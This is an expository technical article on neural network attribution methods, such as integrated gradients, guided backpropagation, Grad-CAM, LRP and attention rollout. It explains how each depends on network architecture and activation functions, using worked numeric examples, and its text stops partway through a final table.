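# Attribution methods and their dependence on network architecture and activation function

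## What does an attribution method need from a network?

An attribution method explains one output of a neural network by giving each input feature a score, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels and the output is the network's score for one class, such as "dog". In a language model, the features may be words or pieces of words. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they differ in what they need from the network. Some need only its outputs. Others work only with a certain activation function, or only if someone has written a formula for every type of layer in the network.

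*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task formally. A network takes an input x with N features, the user picks one of its outputs, S, and the method returns N numbers, R₁ to R_N, each the contribution of one feature to S. The paper's example forecasts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, using the formula C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the forecast is $115,000. The second is the better place for an extra dollar because its coefficient is 10, compared with 1.05 for the first. But the first contributes far more to the total, $105,000 compared with $10,000. Attribution methods mostly aim to measure these contributions to the total. For a linear formula the answer is uncontroversial, and all the methods the paper compares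 on this question give it. They give different answers for neural networks, which are not linear.

### Layers, activation functions and the two passes

A network is a stack of layers, and a simple layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum: h = f(z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The function f is the activation function. Without it, any stack of such layers would collapse into a single weighted sum like the investment formula. Six activation functions matter most for attribution:

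| Activation function | f(z) | Slope f′(z) | f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, z) | 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| tanh (hyperbolic tangent) | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 1 − tanh²(z) | 0 |
| sigmoid, σ | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.5 |
| softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | σ(z) | 0.69 |
| GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) | z·Φ(z) | Φ(z) + z·φ(z) | 0 |
| SiLU (sigmoid linear unit, or Swish) | z·σ(z) | σ(z) + z·σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0 |

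Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Unlike the other functions in the table, ReLU has a slope that is always 0 or 1, so on any given input a ReLU network acts like a linear formula with some of its units switched off. Several attribution methods rely on this. GELU and SiLU, which are common in newer networks, are smooth and dip slightly below zero for negative z. The last column matters because Ancona and colleagues found that one version of relevance propagation stopped giving meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid or softplus, the two functions in the table that do not pass through zero.

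A small network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases shows how a computation runs through these parts. The hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is S = 2h₁ − 3h₂. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the weighted sums are 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, and the output is 6. This computation from input to output is called the forward pass.

The backward pass runs the other way and yields the gradient, the list of rates at which S changes with each input. It starts from the output and multiplies by the weights, which gives 2 at h₁ and −3 at h₂. It then multiplies by the slopes of the activation functions, which are 1 for the active unit and 0 for the inactive one, leaving 2 and 0. Finally, it multiplies by the weights of the first layer and sums the results at each input, which gives 2 for both inputs. These steps follow the chain rule, which gives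 the rate at which an output changes with an input by multiplying the weights and slopes along each path between them and summing over the paths.

Software frameworks such as PyTorch compute gradients automatically by recording each elementary operation of the forward pass in a computation graph. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes how each node of the graph holds a function that turns the gradient at its output into gradients at its inputs. Training depends on these functions, so a new type of layer normally comes with a gradient, but it does not come with a formula for any other quantity that an attribution method might send backward. Much of the dependence on architecture comes from this difference.

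### Two groups of methods, and what their scores should add up to

Backpropagation-based methods compute all the scores by passing a signal backward through the network. The signal may be the true gradient or a version that replaces the slope of each activation function with something else. One simple method multiplies each gradient by its input, which in the small network gives 2 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 2 × 1 = 2 for x₂. These methods are fast because the number of passes does not grow with the number of features. But the scores are hard to relate to any actual change in the output, as Ancona and colleagues note.

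Perturbation-based methods change or remove parts of the input, run the forward pass again and record the difference in the output. Setting x₁ to 0 in the small network changes the output from 6 to −1, a score of 7. Setting x₂ to 0 changes it from 6 to 4, a score of 2. Each score is a real effect on the output that anyone can check. These methods can be slow because every feature or group of features needs its own run; Ancona and colleagues mention a method that could take hours for a single image in 2017. The result also depends on how much the user removes at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, only the larger squares produced a map centred on the main subject.

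Removing a feature means replacing its value with one from a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. Many backpropagation-based methods also use a baseline. The choice of baseline affects the attributions, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, gives each feature a credit of one half when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), it gives all the credit to x₂, because only x₂ changes. Both results are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

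A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline x′: R₁ + … + R_N = S(x) − S(x′). In the small network, with a baseline of zeros, the scores should add up to 6 − 0 = 6. Gradient times input gives 4 + 2 = 6, which matches, but removing one feature at a time gives 7 + 2 = 9. The excess comes from x₁, which adds to h₁ and also holds h₂ at zero, so removing it lowers the output in two ways.

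Some methods pass relevance, the share of the output score assigned to each unit or feature, backward through the network. A related property for these methods is conservation, which requires total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. In the small network, the output's relevance of 6 all goes to h₁ because h₂ contributed nothing. The method then divides it between x₁ and x₂ in proportion to their contributions to h₁'s weighted sum, so they receive 4 and 2. The total is S(x) under conservation and S(x) − S(x′) under completeness, so the two agree only when the output at the baseline is zero.

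### Requirements, from least to most

The least an attribution method needs is access to the network's outputs. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the input at a time and records the change in the output, needs nothing else, so it also works on models that aren't differentiable, such as a forest of decision trees. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library for PyTorch, lists occlusion as suitable for any traditional or neural network model and as using only forward passes.

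Integrated gradients also needs gradients with respect to the input. The user must therefore be able to run a backward pass through the network, and the function the network computes must be differentiable almost everywhere. The method's definition does not depend on the network's layer types.

Information bottleneck attribution requires the user to read and change the activations of one hidden layer. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) mix noise into these activations and tune the amount at each position to let through as little information as possible while preserving the classification. Positions that must stay free of noise get high scores. The network's weights do not change. Tuning the noise requires gradients from the output back to the chosen layer and the typical mean and variance of each activation there. The layer must also preserve the spatial arrangement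 of the image. This method needs access to a hidden layer, which integrated gradients does not, but it doesn't need gradients below that layer, so the two can be only roughly ordered by how much access they require. Grad-CAM also works from a single hidden layer, weighting its activations by their gradients, but according to *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021), it applies only to convolutional models, which slide small filters across an image.

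Guided backpropagation places a requirement on every activation function in the network. The method follows the ordinary backward pass except at ReLU units, where it also blocks negative gradients. This rule is specific to ReLU, so using the method on a network with tanh or SiLU would require choosing a corresponding rule.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a rule for every operation through which relevance passes. The *Developer Documentation* for Julia-XAI, a set of explanation tools for the Julia programming language, notes that LRP was developed for networks of linear layers with ReLU. Fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers fit that description. The attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. A rule for weighted sums does not specify how to divide relevance between them.

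The most demanding methods require a particular network design. Class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, requires an image classifier that averages each of its final feature maps over the whole image and feeds the averages to a single linear layer. If a network ends differently, the user has to replace its final layers and retrain it. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive methods, which start from a trained network, from active ones, which change the architecture or the training. Class activation mapping is passive when the network already has the required final layers and active otherwise.

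### Four senses of "works on any architecture"

The claim that an attribution method works on any architecture can mean one of four things: the code runs, the quantity is defined for the network, the mathematical guarantee holds, or the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network uses to produce its output. A method can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Occlusion and integrated gradients are architecture-independent in the sense that their definitions name no layer type or activation function, but this alone doesn't show that they meet all four conditions on a given network.

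The weakest of these requirements is that the code runs. Captum's matrix lists guided backpropagation as applicable to any differentiable model, with a note that the method makes sense if the model contains ReLUs. The note matters because Captum's code searches the network for ReLU modules and changes the backward step only at those modules. In a network that uses SiLU throughout, it finds none and returns the plain gradient under the name of guided backpropagation. The same thing happens in a ReLU network that calls ReLU as a function instead of using a module, and the documentation warns about this case.

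A user may have run into the problem in *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*, a 2021 thread on the PyTorch forum. The user combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM on an image of skin cancer, got a map with little information, and then found that the network contained Swish and no ReLU modules. The suspicion that Swish caused the poor map is plausible, but the post includes no test of it.

Captum handles such gaps inconsistently. DeepLIFT replaces each slope with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. Captum's implementation has a list of activation modules that includes ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus and GELU but not SiLU, so it uses the ordinary slope for a built-in SiLU layer without warning. Its LRP implementation instead stops with an error at any layer that has no rule, which is less convenient but much safer. By default, the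 only nonlinear activation functions it accepts are ReLU and tanh.

An attribution method can also stay well defined but lose a guarantee when the activation function changes. Gradient times input is defined for every differentiable network, and it was complete in the small ReLU network above. If SiLU replaces ReLU and nothing else changes, the output at (2, 1) becomes 6.52 and the output at zero is still 0, but the two scores are 4.79 and 1.96, which add up to 6.75. The scores added up to the output with ReLU because the network has no biases and ReLU's output always equals its slope times its input, a property SiLU lacks.

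Layer types can break a guarantee in the same way. DeepLIFT was designed to satisfy completeness, but Ancona and colleagues found that it does not when a network multiplies two varying quantities, as the gates of some recurrent networks do. Their example is the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At x = (2, 2), with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 2, yet DeepLIFT in their formulation gives each feature a score of 2, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2 as completeness requires. Captum's current code has a separate rule for products, which would give each feature 1 in this example and so restore completeness.

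Even when a method's guarantee holds, that is little evidence that its scores are faithful to the network. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the input gets a score of exactly zero, even if the network was trained to find dark spots on pale skin. The scores still add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, but the pale pixels get all the credit.

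In practice the failure is usually harder to see because attribution has no ground truth, as Schulz and colleagues point out. An odd-looking map may be wrong, or it may accurately describe a network that works in an odd way. Ancona and colleagues tried to get around this by removing pixels from a handwritten digit in order of their scores and measuring the output of a sigmoid network. Removing pixels in occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but the order from integrated gradients did better after about 20 removals. Occlusion, which lacks completeness, better identified the few pixels that mattered most individually, while integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness, better captured the pixels' joint effect. One digit is thin evidence for a general ranking of the methods, but it is enough to show that neither completeness nor faithfulness guarantees the other.

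### New architectures and closed models

These distinctions matter more because network architectures keep changing. Schulz and colleagues could not report LRP results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, because their implementation of LRP did not support skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. ResNets were about four years old by then. Lee and Millan Arias describe the same problem with transformers. One LRP library for transformers supports Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, but it needs a separate modified copy of each model's code. They argue that this cannot last, because the usual approach requires a new rule for each layer type and people can keep inventing new types. Someone who wants to explain a newly released network may therefore be able to compute its gradient but have no propagation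 rule for it.

A company that offers a model through a web interface typically returns its outputs but withholds the weights, activations and gradients. An outsider can then run neither a backward pass nor a modified layer, regardless of whether the model uses ReLU or SiLU or whether a rule exists for its attention layers. The outsider can still use methods such as occlusion or RISE. Sarpong and Commey recommend RISE for true black-box settings because it needs only the model's outputs on many randomly masked copies of the input. Even these methods need a number to compare before and after each change, and an interface that returns only a label or a passage of text may not supply one.

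## Which gradient methods work on any differentiable network?

The plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all use the true gradient, so they are defined for any differentiable network, whatever layers it contains. They need little more than a backward pass, which anyone with the network's weights can run. Deconvolutional networks, guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation change the backward pass, and what they compute depends on the activation function. Class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and attention rollout each depend on a particular kind of layer.

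TorchRay, a library from Facebook's researchers, uses the ordinary backward function by default for new layer types. Its *Attribution* documentation warns that this default may be wrong for every backpropagation-based method except the plain gradient.

### The plain gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the plain gradient to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. A deep network's score is nonlinear, but near a given image it is approximately linear, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. The size of each weight then indicates how much its pixel matters. Their saliency map, which takes one backward pass to compute, is the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has red, green and blue channels.

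A large value means that a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot. It doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel contributes a lot to the score, as the investment example showed.

Gradient times input comes closer to measuring a contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero:

S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

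The estimate is exact for a linear formula. In the small ReLU network from the previous section, it is too low for x₁, because the hidden unit that switches on when x₁ is removed does not contribute to the gradient at the original input.

Multiplying by the input also makes the maps look sharper, but that sharpness can come from the image rather than the gradient. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera et al., 2021) describes the multiplication as a filter that does not depend on the model. A black-white edge in the photograph can therefore produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

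SmoothGrad deals with a different problem, which is that gradient maps tend to look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a short distance from an image, too short for a person to see any difference, and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply on the way. They concluded that the gradient at one exact point means less than an average over nearby points. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map M for each noisy copy and averages the results:

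M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + ε), with each ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Noise with a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. The same averaging works with any other gradient-based map, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, on about 200 images and mainly with one network, Inception v3. This is decent evidence that SmoothGrad gives cleaner maps, but weak evidence on whether they are more faithful. They admit that the noise in the original maps could accurately reflect how the network classifies images.

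SmoothGrad requires noisy copies of the input to still be meaningful inputs for the network, which is only roughly true even for images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise pushes some values outside the valid range, and attributes part of the remaining noise in the maps, up to 12.6% by its measure, to samples with such values.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient can be zero even when a feature made all the difference to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

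f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the increase. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the plain gradient and gradient times input are both 0.

SmoothGrad hardly helps. With σ = 0.4 (20% of the range from 0 to 2), only about 0.6% of noisy copies of the input fall below 1, so the smoothed gradient averages about 0.006. Roughly three in four runs with 50 samples would return exactly 0.

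Sundararajan and colleagues name the missing property Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a nonzero score. Integrated gradients have this property because they average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and then multiply by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

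In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

The features' scores add up to the whole change in the output, as completeness requires. At each point on the line, the rate at which the output changes with α is the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient for that feature. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and each feature's share of the total is its integrated gradient. This argument doesn't depend on the network's particular layers or activation functions. Because the method uses only gradients of the function as a whole, two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

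Software approximates the integral with a sum over points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were usually enough to come within 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Their sum gives 0.9 for the one-ReLU example with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100, if the software takes ReLU's slope at zero to be 0. Because of completeness, users can easily detect such errors by comparing the total with the actual change in output, and they can add steps if the two differ.

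"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applied integrated gradients without modification to an image classifier, a text classifier, a recurrent translation system and networks that take molecular graphs as input. In one of the molecule networks, several atoms received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. These scores exposed a fault in the architecture, which did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features.

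### Where integrated gradients fail or mislead

The completeness proof for integrated gradients assumes that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, which allows for kinks such as ReLU's at zero. A footnote adds that the network must also be continuous everywhere, and this condition matters more in practice. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point is differentiable almost everywhere, but its slope is 0 on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients miss it. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and the usual pooling layers satisfy both conditions.

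Integrated gradients can miss part of the change in output when a network uses hard routing, because the output can be discontinuous. Mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models, send each token to the few sub-networks ("experts") with the highest routing scores, and the output can jump when a small change in the input swaps one expert for another. For example, a function that equals x below 1 and 3x from 1 upwards jumps by 2 at x = 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, its output rises by 6, but its gradient averages 2, so the integrated gradient is 4 and omits the jump. Using more integration steps would not recover the missing 2. The completeness check detects such a gap but doesn't show which features the missing amount should be attributed to.

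Quantised layers round numbers to a small set of values to save memory and time. Gradient methods still work if only the weights are rounded, because the weights are constants and the output still varies smoothly with the input. Rounding the activations makes the output a step function of the input. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so every method based on the true gradient returns zero. Training code often avoids this by treating the slope of the rounding step as 1. The scores are then no longer zero, but they describe a different function from the one the network computes. For example, if the function rounds x to the nearest whole number, moving x from 0 to 1.4 changes the output by 1, but this substitute gives x a score of 1.4.

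Integrated gradients can't be applied directly to text tokens, because there are no intermediate tokens between one word and another. A language model receives each token as an integer that points to a row in a table of vectors called embeddings. The user therefore has to compute integrated gradients for the embeddings and sum the scores within each vector to get one score per token. The usual baseline is a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that this is not a valid input, but defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

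The points between the baseline and the real embedding generally aren't valid inputs either, whereas every point between a black baseline and a photograph is a darker version of that photograph. Completeness still holds for text, but part of each score reflects how the network behaves on embeddings that never occur in normal use, which has no bearing on real sentences.

### Changing the backward step at ReLU

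In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvolutional network to see which pattern in an image had activated a given unit deep inside a network. It runs the layers in reverse, and at each layer it undoes the pooling, sets negative values in the signal to zero and applies the layer's filters in transposed form. They remove the negative values because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a valid reconstruction of its output should not contain any. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from this zeroing, the steps are the same as in an ordinary backward pass.

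Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two approaches in guided backpropagation. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, also called its pre-activation, and let r be the signal that arrives from the layer above during the backward pass. The rules are:

- The gradient passes r on if z is positive.
- The deconvolutional network passes r on if r is positive.
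- Guided backpropagation passes r on only if both are positive.

In all other cases, the rule passes on 0. With three units, the results are:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation z | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal from above r | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Deconvolutional network | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 is off, so a small change in its weighted sum would not affect the output, and the gradient is 0. The deconvolutional network still passes the full signal of 4, because its rule does not depend on z. Unit 3 is on and lowers the output, and only the gradient keeps this information.

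Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation after deconvolutional networks failed to produce recognisable images from the higher layers of a network without max pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, and a deconvolutional network needs a record of where each maximum was to undo it. Guided backpropagation worked about equally well with and without this record, since the pattern of active ReLUs supplied similar information about the image. The method therefore still depends on ReLU, although it doesn't need max pooling.

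Blocking negative signals can hide an input's influence even in a ReLU network. The earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a gradient of 1 at x = 0.5, because the output equals the input there. The two minus signs cancel in the full gradient, but the backward signal has passed through only one of them when it reaches the ReLU, so its value there is −1. The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation both block this signal and give x a score of 0. The score is 0 at every value of x, so both methods fail Sensitivity(a), as Sundararajan and colleagues also found.

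Guided backpropagation became popular because its maps are sharp, but sharpness is a poor reason to trust them, since they can be almost the same for different classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method's map for "cat" was nearly identical to its map for "dog".

With other activation functions, it is unclear even what guided backpropagation's rule should be. A ReLU with a negative pre-activation has an output and slope of 0, but a tanh unit with a pre-activation of −1 outputs −0.76 and has a slope of 0.42. If the three units in the table used tanh, the gradient would be 0.07, 1.68 and −0.02, so unit 2, whose ReLU output was 0, would have the largest effect. Guided backpropagation could block unit 2's signal because z is negative, which would discard most of the gradient, or let it through because the signal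 is positive, which would make z irrelevant. The original reason for removing negative signals also does not apply to tanh, since its outputs are often negative.

GELU adds another complication because its slope is slightly negative for some negative inputs. At z = −1 the slope is −0.083, so the backward step turns a positive signal of 4 into −0.33. The result therefore depends on whether the method removes negative values before or after multiplying by the slope. The order makes no difference with ReLU, so the original definition did not have to specify one.

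Someone could pick a convention for each activation function and the code would run, but the definition of guided backpropagation gives no basis for the choice. Ancona and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because they wanted methods that would work across several architectures and activation functions.

### Excitation backpropagation and non-negative activations

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, replace the gradient with a probability. Starting from the output, the method picks a "winning" unit in the layer below, then a winner in the layer below that, and so on. A unit's score is its probability of winning. If unit i has won, the probability that its input unit j wins next is

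P(j | i) = aⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ aₖwₖᵢ

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼᵢ is the weight from j to i, and the sum runs only over inputs with non-negative weights. Inputs with negative weights have a probability of zero.

Suppose a unit has three inputs with activations 3, 1 and 2 and weights 2, 2 and −1. The first two products are 6 and 2, so those inputs are selected with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The third has probability 0 because its weight is negative. If the second activation were −1 instead of 1, the first two products would be 6 and −2, giving 1.5 and −0.5, which are not valid probabilities. The method therefore assumes that activations are never negative, which both ReLU and sigmoid guarantee.

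For activation functions that can go below zero but have a minimum, Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose shifting all the activations up. Their printed formula adds the minimum, but for tanh that would add −1 and push the values further down, so they must have meant its absolute value. Even with this correction, the shift can assign signal to a unit that added nothing to the weighted sum. If two tanh units with equal weights output 0.9 and 0, the shift turns the outputs into 1.9 and 1, and the second unit gets about a third of the signal.

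The same repair would distort GELU much less, because GELU's minimum is only about −0.17. It doesn't work for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant and so has no minimum. The input can also be a problem, because image classifiers often subtract the average colour from each pixel, which makes some pixel values negative. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore stop the signal at a hidden layer, before it reaches the pixels.

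The method also needs a rule for each type of layer. ReLU and max pooling pass the signal as in an ordinary backward pass, while convolutional, fully connected and average pooling layers use the formula above. For a normalisation layer that rescales each unit by the activity of its neighbours, the rule ignores the rescaling. This is a reasonable choice, but every new layer type would require another one.

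### Methods that depend on a layer type

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) applies class activation mapping (CAM) to classifiers whose last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. The network averages each map over all positions (global average pooling) and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Because both steps are linear, taking the weighted sum at every position first and then averaging gives the same score. These weighted sums at each position form the class activation map.

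Suppose a network has two feature maps with two positions each. The first has the values 4 and 0, the second has 1 and 3, and the class weights are 3 and −1. Both maps average 2, so the class score is 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. The weighted sums are 11 at the left position and −3 at the right, and their average is also 4. The map of weighted sums shows that all the evidence for the class is on the left. If the network had a ReLU or another hidden layer after the averaging, the order of averaging and weighting could not be swapped, and the feature maps would have no class weights.

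Most popular classifiers of the time had further layers there. Zhou and colleagues removed them from AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet and retrained the rest on 1.3 million images. They describe the usual loss in accuracy as 1–2%, but in their table the share of images for which the top guess was wrong rose by 2.2 percentage points for VGG, 3.1 for GoogLeNet and 8.5 for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers recovered most of AlexNet's loss. The resulting map explains the rebuilt network, not the original.

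Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding by getting the weights from gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score y with respect to every position in feature map Aᵏ and average it:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ at each position, where Z is the number of positions

The final map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where the ReLU removes regions that count against the class. In the example above, α₁ is 1.5 and α₂ is −0.5, so the left position gets 5.5 and the right gets −1.5, which becomes 0. This is the class activation map divided by 2, with negative values set to 0. Apart from this ReLU step, Grad-CAM and class activation mapping agree up to a constant factor on networks with the final layers that class activation mapping requires.

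The ReLU in the formula is part of the method, and the network itself does not need one. Whatever comes after the feature maps only has to be differentiable, so Selvaraju and colleagues could apply Grad-CAM to networks that caption images or answer questions about them. On the VGG-16 classifier, it drew boxes around objects about as accurately as class activation mapping did on a rebuilt version of the network. Its top-1 localisation error was 56.5%, against 57.2% for class activation mapping, and its top-5 error was 46.4%, against 45.1%. Grad-CAM left the network unchanged, so there was no loss of classification accuracy.

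Grad-CAM's map is coarse because the last convolutional layer, in VGG-16 for example, divides the image into only 14 × 14 positions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the output of guided backpropagation to recover fine detail, but guided backpropagation depends on ReLU, so Guided Grad-CAM does too.

Grad-CAM's remaining requirement is a spatial feature map, a layer whose activations form a grid matching places in the image. Its developers and Captum's both describe it as a method for convolutional networks, but the formula contains no convolution. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tests Grad-CAM on Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows and merges neighbouring image patches between stages. Each stage produces a grid of features, so Grad-CAM can be applied, and its scores were in the same range as on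 two convolutional networks. However, the images were only 64 × 64, so Swin's last grid had just 2 × 2 positions, which is too coarse to locate much.

The plain vision transformer (ViT) is less suitable for Grad-CAM. It turns the image into a sequence of patches and adds a class token, and the classifier usually reads only that token. A user can arrange the patches back into a grid, but the final layer's patch outputs don't affect the prediction when the classifier ignores them. Their gradients are all zero and Grad-CAM returns a blank map, so the user has to choose an earlier layer. Jia and colleagues paired ViT with attention rollout instead.

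Attention rollout does not use gradients at all. In a self-attention layer, each token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. A softmax function produces the weights, which are positive and add up to 1 for each token, so one can read them as proportions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, follow these proportions down to the input. They average the attention weights W over the layer's attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention step. The residual connection carries each token past the attention layer unchanged, and they account for it by mixing W half and half with the identity matrix:

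A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices across all layers gives the share of each input token in each final token. Suppose a model has two layers and two tokens. In the first layer, token 1 draws 90% from itself and 10% from token 2, while token 2 draws 20% from token 1. In the second layer, token 1 draws 75% from itself and 25% from token 2. These percentages include the residual connections. The share of input token 1 in final token 1 is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725, and the remaining 0.275 comes from input token 2.

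Abnar and Zuidema call their methods "task/architecture agnostic", meaning they work on any network that uses self-attention. A convolutional network has no attention matrix to multiply. Even for transformers, the user may have to switch to slower attention software, because the fastest never stores the full matrix. Rollout also ignores what information the tokens carry and does not model the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states change.

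The evidence for rollout is mixed. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then compared attention scores with the effect of blanking out each word. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. They also tested DistilBERT, a pretrained model, on movie reviews. This time they compared the scores with input gradients, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The large improvement on the small model may not carry over to models that people use.

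In language models that generate text, each token can attend only to earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the sequence and recommend correcting for it. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, adapted rollout to such a model and found large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the same restriction.

Attention rollout is class-agnostic by default. The attention weights are the same whichever output the user asks about, so a picture of a cat and a dog gets a single map for both. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the attention heads, which Abnar and Zuidema had averaged. This can make the map depend on the chosen output, but it requires a backward pass as well as explicit attention.

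### Removing biases to make attribution cheap

Another option is to change the network so that a cheap method gives the same result as an expensive one. Gradient times input needs one gradient, while integrated gradients need dozens or hundreds. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, identify a class of networks on which the two methods agree. These networks are nonnegatively homogeneous, which means that multiplying the input by any α ≥ 0 multiplies the output by the same number:

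F(αx) = αF(x)

In such a network, the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input. Its average along the line therefore equals the gradient at the input, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero reduces to gradient times input.

A related result covers functions such as x₁·x₂, where doubling both inputs quadruples the output. If scaling every input by α multiplies the output by αᵏ, the integrated gradient is gradient times input divided by k. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), k is 2 and gradient times input is 1 for each feature, so each feature's integrated gradient is one half, as in the example from the previous section.

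To build a homogeneous network, one removes the bias from every layer and uses only activation functions and pooling that satisfy the condition. ReLU, leaky ReLU, average pooling and max pooling all do. Tanh, sigmoid, GELU and SiLU do not, because doubling their input does not double their output. The softmax in attention fails for the same reason, so removing the biases from an ordinary transformer would not make it homogeneous.

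The one-ReLU example shows what a network can lose. Both of the 1s in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) are biases. Without them the function becomes −ReLU(−x), which is 0 for every positive x. The two attribution methods now agree, but only because the network no longer does anything with positive inputs. Large networks have more ways to compensate when they train without biases from the start. In the ImageNet tests by Hesse and colleagues, top-5 accuracy fell only slightly:

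| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases | Difference between the two methods with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
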